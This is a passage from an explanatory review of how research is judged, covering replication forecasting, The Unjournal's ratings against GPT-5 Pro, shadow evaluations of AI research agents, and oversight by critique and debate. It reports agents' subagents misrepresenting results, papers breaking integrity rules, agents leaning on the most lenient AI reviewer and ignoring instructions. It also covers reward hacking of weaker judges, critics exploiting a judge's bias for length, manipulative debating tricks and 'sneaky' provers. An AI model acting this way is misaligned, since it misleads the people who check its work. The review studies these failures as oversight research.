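In round 2 the teams could train on round 1 outcomes from the same programme, while round 3 used studies of health behaviour from another project. The systems still ranked the round 3 claims fairly well, but their probabilities were often too high, perhaps because 55% of the claims in round 2 had replicated and only 46% did in round 3. These figures use each team's best model in each round, so they somewhat overstate the systems' performance. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the organisers want models that consistently score below 0.20 before anyone relies on them. *Predicting Replicability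 Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median accuracy of 63% and a median AUC of 0.66 for round 2. Those results are somewhat worse than the human forecasts in SCORE, though the claims were different. The top models roughly matched or beat earlier efforts, depending on the comparison.

A much simpler method, a statistical measure called predictive power, may work as well. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares it with prediction markets on 70 replicated studies. The markets overestimated the chance of replication, while the probabilities from predictive power were close to the actual replication rates. Anyone who claims that an AI judge understands which studies are sound should first show that it does better than this measure.

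Few of these results are about language models. Saynova and Hansson (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had models play the participants in behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. F1 was 77% for Mistral 7B, 67% for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, and 55% for Qwen 2 7B. If half the studies had replicated, calling them all replicable would give an F1 of 67%, so these scores are weak evidence of skill. All four models are also well behind current ones.

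People and software can also forecast together. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading bots on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its authors' records. The bots then traded alongside human participants for 12 hours on studies whose outcomes were still unpublished. The mixed markets matched or beat bot-only markets in four of the six fields, all but marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so one surprising outcome could change its result.

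### The Unjournal's ratings

repliCATS answers one narrow question about a paper. The Unjournal, which evaluates mostly economics and social-science working papers, asks experts for a much broader assessment and pays them for it. It doesn't accept or reject papers. Each one typically gets two evaluators, who write a report and give nine ratings. The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators* explain how these work.

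Seven of the ratings are percentiles, covering qualities such as methods, strength of evidence and usefulness to practitioners. A 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research in its area that the evaluator has come across in the past three years. The other two ratings use a 0 to 5 scale of journal quality. One is for where the paper should be published, and the other predicts where it will be. The evaluator gives every rating a 90% credible interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The authors have two weeks to respond, and then The Unjournal normally publishes the reports, ratings and response together.

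The ratings for a paper's methods and for how interesting its question is are separate, whereas an accept-or-reject decision combines the two. Testers can also check the prediction about the journal once the paper is published. If an evaluator judges uncertainty well, about 90% of the intervals will contain the actual result. Testers can't check the percentiles this way, because nobody observes a paper's true percentile.

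Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues worked with The Unjournal to compare its evaluators with GPT-5 Pro in *Just Ask the Model* (2026). The model received each paper with the rating instructions in a single prompt. The table covers 45 papers and uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Criterion | Two human evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and the human average | GPT-5 Pro's average rating minus the humans' |
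|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

The second column's figures are biased upward relative to the first's, because an average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and so easier to agree with. When Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this in the overall rating, GPT-5 Pro's correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.44, practically the same as between two humans. By this measure the model is about as useful as one more evaluator, although with 45 papers both correlations are very uncertain.

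Ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes account of how far apart the ratings are, gives the opposite result. It is 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average, and 0.57 between two humans. Compressing every rating evenly towards the middle would not lower this correlation, so the model probably failed to identify some of the papers that people rated unusually high or low, which are the ones for which an evaluation matters most.

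The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, so GPT-5 Pro may have seen some of them in training. The comparison shows how closely the model's ratings resemble those of human evaluators, who hardly agreed with one another on open science. Neither the model nor the evaluators have been tested on whether the papers they rate highly hold up in replication.

### What a replication can't settle

Whether a claim counts as replicated depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers for SCORE. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 55% of the claims replicated. The rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success. A forecaster who is well calibrated for one definition will be far too optimistic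 or pessimistic for another.

A replication also shows only whether a result recurs. Suppose a questionnaire measures happiness by asking people how satisfied they are, and measures satisfaction by asking how happy they are. The two will correlate every time, but we learn almost nothing from the correlation. Fraser and colleagues make the same point about badly designed measures. Trivial results can also replicate perfectly. Another SCORE analysis found that different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related, according to the Center for Open Science, so a good forecast of replication can't replace a full review. This is partly why repliCATS collects written reasons as well as numbers, since the reasons can show that an expert expected a result to recur but doubted that it meant much.

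Expert groups also take a lot of time. In the repliCATS workshops, a group took a little under 30 minutes per claim, so five people spend about two and a half hours in total. At that rate, 3,000 claims take 7,500 hours, most of it from volunteers. Novices may sometimes be enough. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, had both experts and novices judge claims from COVID-19 preprints, and concluded that judging some findings may not require expertise. A replication takes far more resources than either kind of group, but it also provides much more information. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that forecasts had some value but were a poor substitute for repeating the study.

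Replication outcomes can take years to arrive. repliCATS finished its first 3,000 assessments in November 2020, and SCORE published its main results in April 2026. An AI judge tested on that schedule would be obsolete before anyone knew how well it had done. Testers can avoid most of the wait by using completed replications and keeping the outcomes secret, as in the Predicting Replicability Challenge. They can also ask scientists to grade work on a question that those scientists have already answered, but whose answer they have not yet published.

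## Original authors grade an agent's answer: shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, use the term "shadow evaluation" for a test in which an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a conference.

Most tests of AI research agents set a task with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small model faster, so that software can score the result. These tests are objective and cost little to run, but they leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle a question and noticing that an approach has failed. Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, as Lu and colleagues did with their three workshop manuscripts. But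 conference decisions are noisy, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. A reviewer with only a few hours may also be unable to tell whether a finding is correct or new.

A shadow evaluation can give an agent a question as open as the one the original researchers faced, and the graders have spent months on that question. Nobody has published the answer, so the agent can't have memorised it and can't look it up. The approach grew out of *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which argued that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do, because they favour precisely specified tasks.

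### Two questions and six days

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, is about the "personas" of language models, or stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. It examines whether researchers can measure and control them by changing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The usual alternative is to change its activations (the values it computes while running).

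The second paper, from a group at the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm also had to depend on a property specific to these models, so a general-purpose method wouldn't fully answer the question.

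The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and advised on how much computing power the agent would need. The agent for each question ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools). It had a virtual computer, web access, $3,000 of model credits and more credits for GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. It could also start subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions.

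Each agent had five days at first. Both handed in papers that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of experiments they would run with more time. The team gave them one more day, fixed a software fault, and asked them to rewrite their papers, which were very hard to read. Otherwise the agents did the work themselves, from reading the literature to running hundreds of experiments.

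### What the authors thought of the papers

David Africa reviewed the personas paper and Viet Nguyen the TabPFN paper, each as a lead author of the original.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

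Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "proof by example". He accepted the experiments, because he knew from his own work that those signals do not work, but he rejected the conclusion. He also recognised the alarm that the agent proposed instead as one of two published methods, but the agent's paper described it too inconsistently for him to tell which. The alarm had beaten two established methods on artificial changes to the data, with an AUC of 0.76, but its AUC fell to 0.60 on real changes.

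Africa thought the agent had picked its five personality traits arbitrarily. The agent trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the traits mainly by counting those words, which could make its control over the traits look better than it was. The paper also didn't show what anyone could do by changing weights that they couldn't do by changing activations.

Despite their criticisms, both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in the agent's finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly in general. Earlier research had found that training on a narrow set of harmful answers can have this effect. Nguyen praised the honest account of limitations in the paper he reviewed.

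### Five ways of going wrong

The team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires. They rejected their own best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as substantial findings.
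- They didn't find creative ways around problems. When a hypothesis failed, they moved to a narrower one instead of designing a stronger test or reframing the question.
- They rarely went back far enough. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but never changed direction again.
- They managed their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The two agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 in credits, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.
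- They forgot or ignored instructions, including the limit of nine pages. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for length before any reviewer read them.

The evidence for the last two is strong, because anyone can check a page count or a bill. The others depend more on interpretation. Some of the study's own coauthors think the agents failed because they reasoned badly or stuck to an early belief, not because they lacked creativity.

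Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures. The new agent improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with a real change in it. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left little for a large experiment or for writing the paper. It again produced a negative result with no new contribution. This makes it less likely that the failures were specific to one model or scaffold, although the published author grades cover only the two Opus papers.

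### When an agent reviews its own paper

The agents also had AI reviewers. A subagent assessed each draft and could see only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

The subagent never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues give the number of rounds as "dozens" in one place and fifteen in another, including ten on the TabPFN paper. The subagent still tended to be too generous, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright. The Stanford tool was even more generous and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave the tool's opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed. An agent that can choose among several AI judges may therefore rely on the most lenient one.

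Kirgis and colleagues matched the authors' main objections to the closest points in the agents' final self-reviews:

| Paper | Author's objection | Closest point in the self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and nearly independent, the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Counting typical words is a weak and possibly circular measure | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
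| Personas | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | A 40-line hedged passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| Personas | Changing weights has no clear advantage over changing activations | The paper makes no clear positive claim about control |
| Personas | The training texts are few, with little justification for their size or coverage | Training on a harmless tone could hardly have produced harmful actions |
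| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed alarm repeats earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf and weak, and the result mostly confirms what people expected |
| TabPFN | The paper is unclear and poorly validated | It beats the agent's own versions of rival methods, not their released code |

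The reviews match closely on the hand-picked traits, the word counts, the hedging and the leap from a few failed signals to a general claim, which were among the most serious objections to either paper. In other rows the two reviewers made different points. Africa wanted a reason for the size and coverage of the training texts, while the self-review's objection was that the experiment probably could not have found anything. Nguyen named the two earlier methods, which is more useful to an author than being told that a method is off-the-shelf.

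Some objections in the authors' full reviews have no counterpart in this comparison. Africa asked for another control, a model trained on general instructions. Nguyen noticed that the main text and an appendix described two completely different detectors, a contradiction that a careful reader could have found without knowing the field.

The AI reviews were also long, which makes some matches likely. Kirgis and colleagues found that the reviews buried the worst problems among minor ones. The team didn't count how many of the AI criticisms the authors would have called wrong or trivial.

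The agents responded to most criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but harder to read and no more interesting. Sometimes they did more. After a first score of 3 out of 10, the personas agent ran stronger experiments, as the reviewer had asked. It also compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget and found that its main claim was wrong. This was good scientific practice, but the agent had no better idea to replace the claim, and Africa then objected that the paper had little point.

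Kirgis and colleagues see a "generator-verifier gap" in which the models were better at recognising bad research than at doing good research. If an AI judge could reliably recognise good research, developers could use it to train better research agents. But as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers were bad, so a judge that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. It would be easy to test for this by running the same subagent on the original personas paper, which is now public, and on other papers that experts rate highly.

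### Two papers and their graders

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents would fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The detailed reviews are therefore more informative than the count, and the inference that Nguyen rejected is a mistake no matter how many other papers the agent might have written well.

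The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he would leave this out of a real review. He had wanted a space of traits that researchers could search when training future personas. The agent's question called for traits that could be measured, combined and controlled, but left out that aim. A paper could therefore answer the question as written and still disappoint an author by taking a different approach.

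Africa and Nguyen also coauthored the study, and one of its designers helped write the TabPFN paper. Several of the designers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, but reply that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality" and have invited other experts to judge the results. Outsiders can fully do so only for the personas paper, because the agent's TabPFN paper and its detailed logs remain private until the original paper is public. The quoted faults support the reply, since someone with no stake in either project could also object to hand-picked traits or a conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts. Bias is more likely to have moved a score between 1 and 3 than to have turned an acceptance into a rejection.

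Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that the authors would give an agent's paper at least a weak accept. The median was 30%, but the answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Nine of eleven wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. The researchers say in the essay that they want "adversarial collaborators", people who disagree with them, on the core team in future.

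The study also has no human control, in which other researchers would get the same questions and six days, and Africa and Nguyen would grade their papers. The original authors had taken months, and a good researcher might also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in a week. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents had only one question from each original paper, that the original authors objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number, and that the agents left credits unspent. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the agents ran out of time, but it doesn't show what score a person would have got.

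A better test could give each question to an agent and to a human team outside the original group, with the same time and computing budget. An editor would put all the papers into a common format and style, since heavily hedged AI prose is easy to recognise. The original authors and independent experts in the same field would then grade the papers without knowing who wrote them. If the original authors were harsher than the independent experts on every paper that took a different approach from their own, that would suggest they favour their own approach. If they were harsher only on AI papers, they might be recognising the AI's style despite the editing.

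More papers would also make the success rate less uncertain. With two rejections out of two, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 78%. Twenty rejections out of twenty would lower that limit to 14%. But twenty questions could cost up to $60,000 in model credits for the agents alone, and experts would need days to review each paper.

### Published targets and newer models

*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in the natural sciences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, specialised AI systems wrote full papers, and experts in the field compared each one with an original study. The experts hadn't written the original studies, so they had less reason to favour the original approach, but they also knew the question less well. The studies were already public, so a system with web access might have found the published answer.

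Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The team couldn't fully use Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer agents are better at shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on four- to eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. However, OpenAI is reporting on its own work, and most open-ended projects take much longer than a day.

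*Into the Unknown* is closer to a shadow evaluation. Ten scientists set follow-ups to their own papers, and the models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5. However, Astra graded the follow-up papers, and the scientists only checked its verdicts. According to Inc. Russia, they agreed with Astra about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only around two-thirds. Without the pass rates, nobody can tell how much of that agreement is due to chance. The disagreement about quality does suggest that an AI judge can't yet replace the scientists who set the question.

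Opus 4.8 was tested in both studies, with apparently opposite results for honesty. In *Into the Unknown*, every one of its papers broke at least one integrity rule, while Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. In their study, subagents misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught the errors before the final draft. This checking may explain part of the difference. The studies also applied different standards. A paper in *Into the Unknown* could fail for a single claim of work that wasn't done, whereas Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that made a result more marketable.

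A study from November 2026 had many more papers and a blind comparison, but used AI judges. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that agents published 936 studies over twelve weeks, on broad themes that people had chosen. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with similar human preprints, with these average scores out of 10, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

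| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The lower novelty scores fit Africa's and Nguyen's complaints about the lack of a useful new contribution. By the study's count, 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

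The scores for rigour look very different from the 2 and 1 out of 4 that Africa and Nguyen gave for quality. The later agents may have done better work, since they repeated calculations and criticised each other's plans. But the judges may also have rewarded careful wording and long lists of checks, which are easier to see in a manuscript than a bad choice of data. The study found that text-only reviews overlooked errors in the code. In a journal the agents set up in the final week, reviewers also ran the code on the original data and found flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed.

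## Critique and debate as help for a human judge

Africa and Nguyen could grade the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Most judges have less information about the research than the system that produced it. The system may have run hundreds of experiments, and the judge may work in another field and have only an afternoon to review the work. AI models could help such a judge by pointing out flaws, debating each other, or learning to write work that is easier to check.

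### Sandwiching

To test this kind of help, researchers need a judge who doesn't know the answer, but they need the answer themselves to tell whether the judge got it right. They usually use a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. The testers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts do the task with the model's help, and without help from experts.
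3. Experts supply the correct answers.
4. The testers compare the non-experts' score with the scores that they and the model get separately.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable chatbot followed this pattern. Many later experiments replace the non-experts with a weaker model, which is cheaper. Sandwiching can't cover questions that no expert can answer. For those, researchers have to assume that help that works for non-experts today will also work for experts who face a more capable system.

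### One claim and three kinds of help

Suppose a paper reports that coating wheat seeds with a soil bacterium raised yields by 18% in a dry year. The judge works for a foundation and isn't an agronomist. A map in the appendix shows that all the treated plots lay at the bottom of a slope, where the soil holds more water, so the bacterium may have had no effect.

With **critique**, a model reads the paper and lists possible flaws, including the position of the plots. The judge looks at the map, confirms that the treated plots were lower down, and rejects the paper's claim. The model might also say that the paper never gives the number of plots, but the judge finds the number on page 4 and ignores that criticism. The method assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

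In a **debate**, one model argues that the bacterium raised yields and another argues that it didn't. The opponent points to the slope. The supporter replies that the researchers adjusted the yields for soil moisture. The opponent answers that they measured moisture only once, on the day after heavy rain, when the whole field was wet. The judge checks the date of the measurement and picks a winner. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Developers can also train models through debate by rewarding the winner.

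**Prover-verifier training** takes place before the judge sees anything. Developers would need a large collection of field trials for which they already know whether the treatment worked:

1. A strong model, the prover, writes analyses of the trials. In some it tries to be correct, and in others it plays a "sneaky" role and argues convincingly for the wrong answer.
2. A weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell the correct analyses from the wrong ones.
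3. The developers reward the prover for correct analyses that the verifier accepts and, in its sneaky role, for wrong ones that it accepts.
4. They repeat the cycle, and the prover gradually learns to write correct analyses that the verifier can follow.

For the wheat paper, such a prover might start with the map instead of a complicated statistical model. The method assumes that people can check what a weak model can check, and that the developers have enough correct answers to train on.

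### Critics for summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large test of critique at OpenAI. Paid labellers read a summary of some aspect of a passage and listed as many flaws as they could. Some labellers also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could adopt or edit. In part of the test, the summary writers had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

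A labeller who sees eight criticisms may accept some that are wrong. The writers of the misleading summaries therefore checked every criticism, and considered 71% valid when labellers had help and 73% when they did not. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the additional criticisms concerned minor flaws.

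Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often recognise a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. In those cases, the model is of little use as a critic to a judge who has to check the flaw. The gap between recognising and explaining flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models.

Two years later OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. It learned from examples in which trainers inserted mistakes into code written by ChatGPT and described them as if they had just found them, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

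However, the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so they mainly removed false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that developers can adjust the critic to report more bugs, but it will then report more false ones too. OpenAI had trained the critic only on short answers.

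Research on prover-verifier training is less advanced. Kirchner and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), applied it to primary-school mathematics and found a tension between getting answers right and making solutions easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two goals by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that it is easier to verify. The solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but this has not yet been properly tested with human readers.

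### Debates about a hidden text

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and they wrote that finding out whether debate works with human judges would take much more research.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises later tests of debate that used text. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long passages, and the short debates didn't significantly improve the judges' answers. In 2023 Michael and colleagues tried again with judges who could not read the passage. Debates between skilled people helped these judges, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

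Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger models were more persuasive advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

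In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate between AIs helped judges who could not see the passage being debated, and that the judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. There, debate gave smaller gains over consultancy and did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

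A likely explanation is that the debaters in the earlier tests helped mainly by quoting evidence the judge couldn't see, as discussed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In the wheat example, a judge without the appendix would learn a great deal from a debater who described the map. Reviewers normally have the whole paper, so debate helps them only if it makes the paper easier to understand, and tests that hide the text probably overstate how much it would help.

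### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see everything, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic running on the same strong model agreed or disagreed with the proposer before the judge decided. The researchers compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The last column shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct and incorrect solutions.

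| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

In five pairs of critic and judge, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in these pairs also did much less checking after a critic gave its view, and treated that view as evidence in itself. In the other three pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Five pairs are too few to establish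 a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique would have been almost as good as a debate and taken less work.

Rebuttals may matter more in training. Developers often train a model by having another model grade its answers. The trained model may then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of improving at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's grades rose while the share of correct answers fell. They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong.

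With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and did not fall afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. The model exploited an even weaker judge sooner, but adding a round of rebuttal compensated for this.

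In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The team had to limit the critic to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A critic may need no more than 150 words for a competition problem, but an expert could easily need more to explain a flaw in a research paper.

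### People who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The team recruited about half of the participants because they held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In a separate group with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

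The improvement is statistically significant, but part of it may not reflect better judgement. If the debates had only confused people and made them guess between the two options, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the improvement. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in this condition, so the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67% and includes the 50% expected from guessing. The group with an adviser started near 50%, so guessing would have raised its accuracy little.

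Combining several judges looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. This fits the repliCATS procedure, in which members discuss a paper but give their final estimates privately.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of identical models, members in the minority switched to the majority view more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models. A developer who wants a panel of AI judges should therefore probably mix models and have them vote.

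### Persuasive and wrong

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue about who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or early framing meant to anchor the judge. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

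The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study used only four stories. The team also kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average piece of jargon probably has a smaller effect. In a real debate both sides could use tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this because they gave tricks to only one side at a time.

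People with little knowledge may also be the easiest to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models' arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. False arguments worked less well only on people who were already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model than when it was a person. Participants heard only one side, and the main argument for debate is that an opponent could have pointed out the falsehoods.

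Judges may have some idea of when they are right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A foundation could accept confident verdicts and send the other papers to specialists, although at that rate about a quarter of the confident verdicts would be wrong.

### Why the errors must be known

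Most of these experiments score only the verdict, and a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a critic of the wheat paper says that 40 plots are too few, when 40 is plenty, and the judge rejects the paper without noticing the slope. The verdict is correct, so the critic counts as helpful. But the same criticism would lead the judge to reject a sound trial with 40 plots. To catch this, testers have to know what is wrong with the paper and ask the judge to name it.

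Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets for this purpose. Each contains long solutions to difficult questions, and for most of the flawed ones, experts have marked where the error is or explained it. The longer version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), describes how the team made them:

- **Adversarial MedQA** has 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong. Two clinicians assessed each of GPT-4's answers without seeing the answer key, and typically spent 29 minutes on a question.
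- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has correct and deceptive solutions to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive ones, and experts, most of them with PhDs, revised 165 of the 198 to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access.
- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 questions in mathematics, science and finance. GPT-4 inserted an error into each expert solution, and the team checked and corrected the results by hand.
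- **Python650** has about 650 programming problems. Half come with a bug that GPT-4 inserted, that software tests confirmed, and that GPT-4 then failed to find. The dataset also contains arguments for and against each program.
- **CELS** has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued both sides of each question, and at least two experts checked every sentence.

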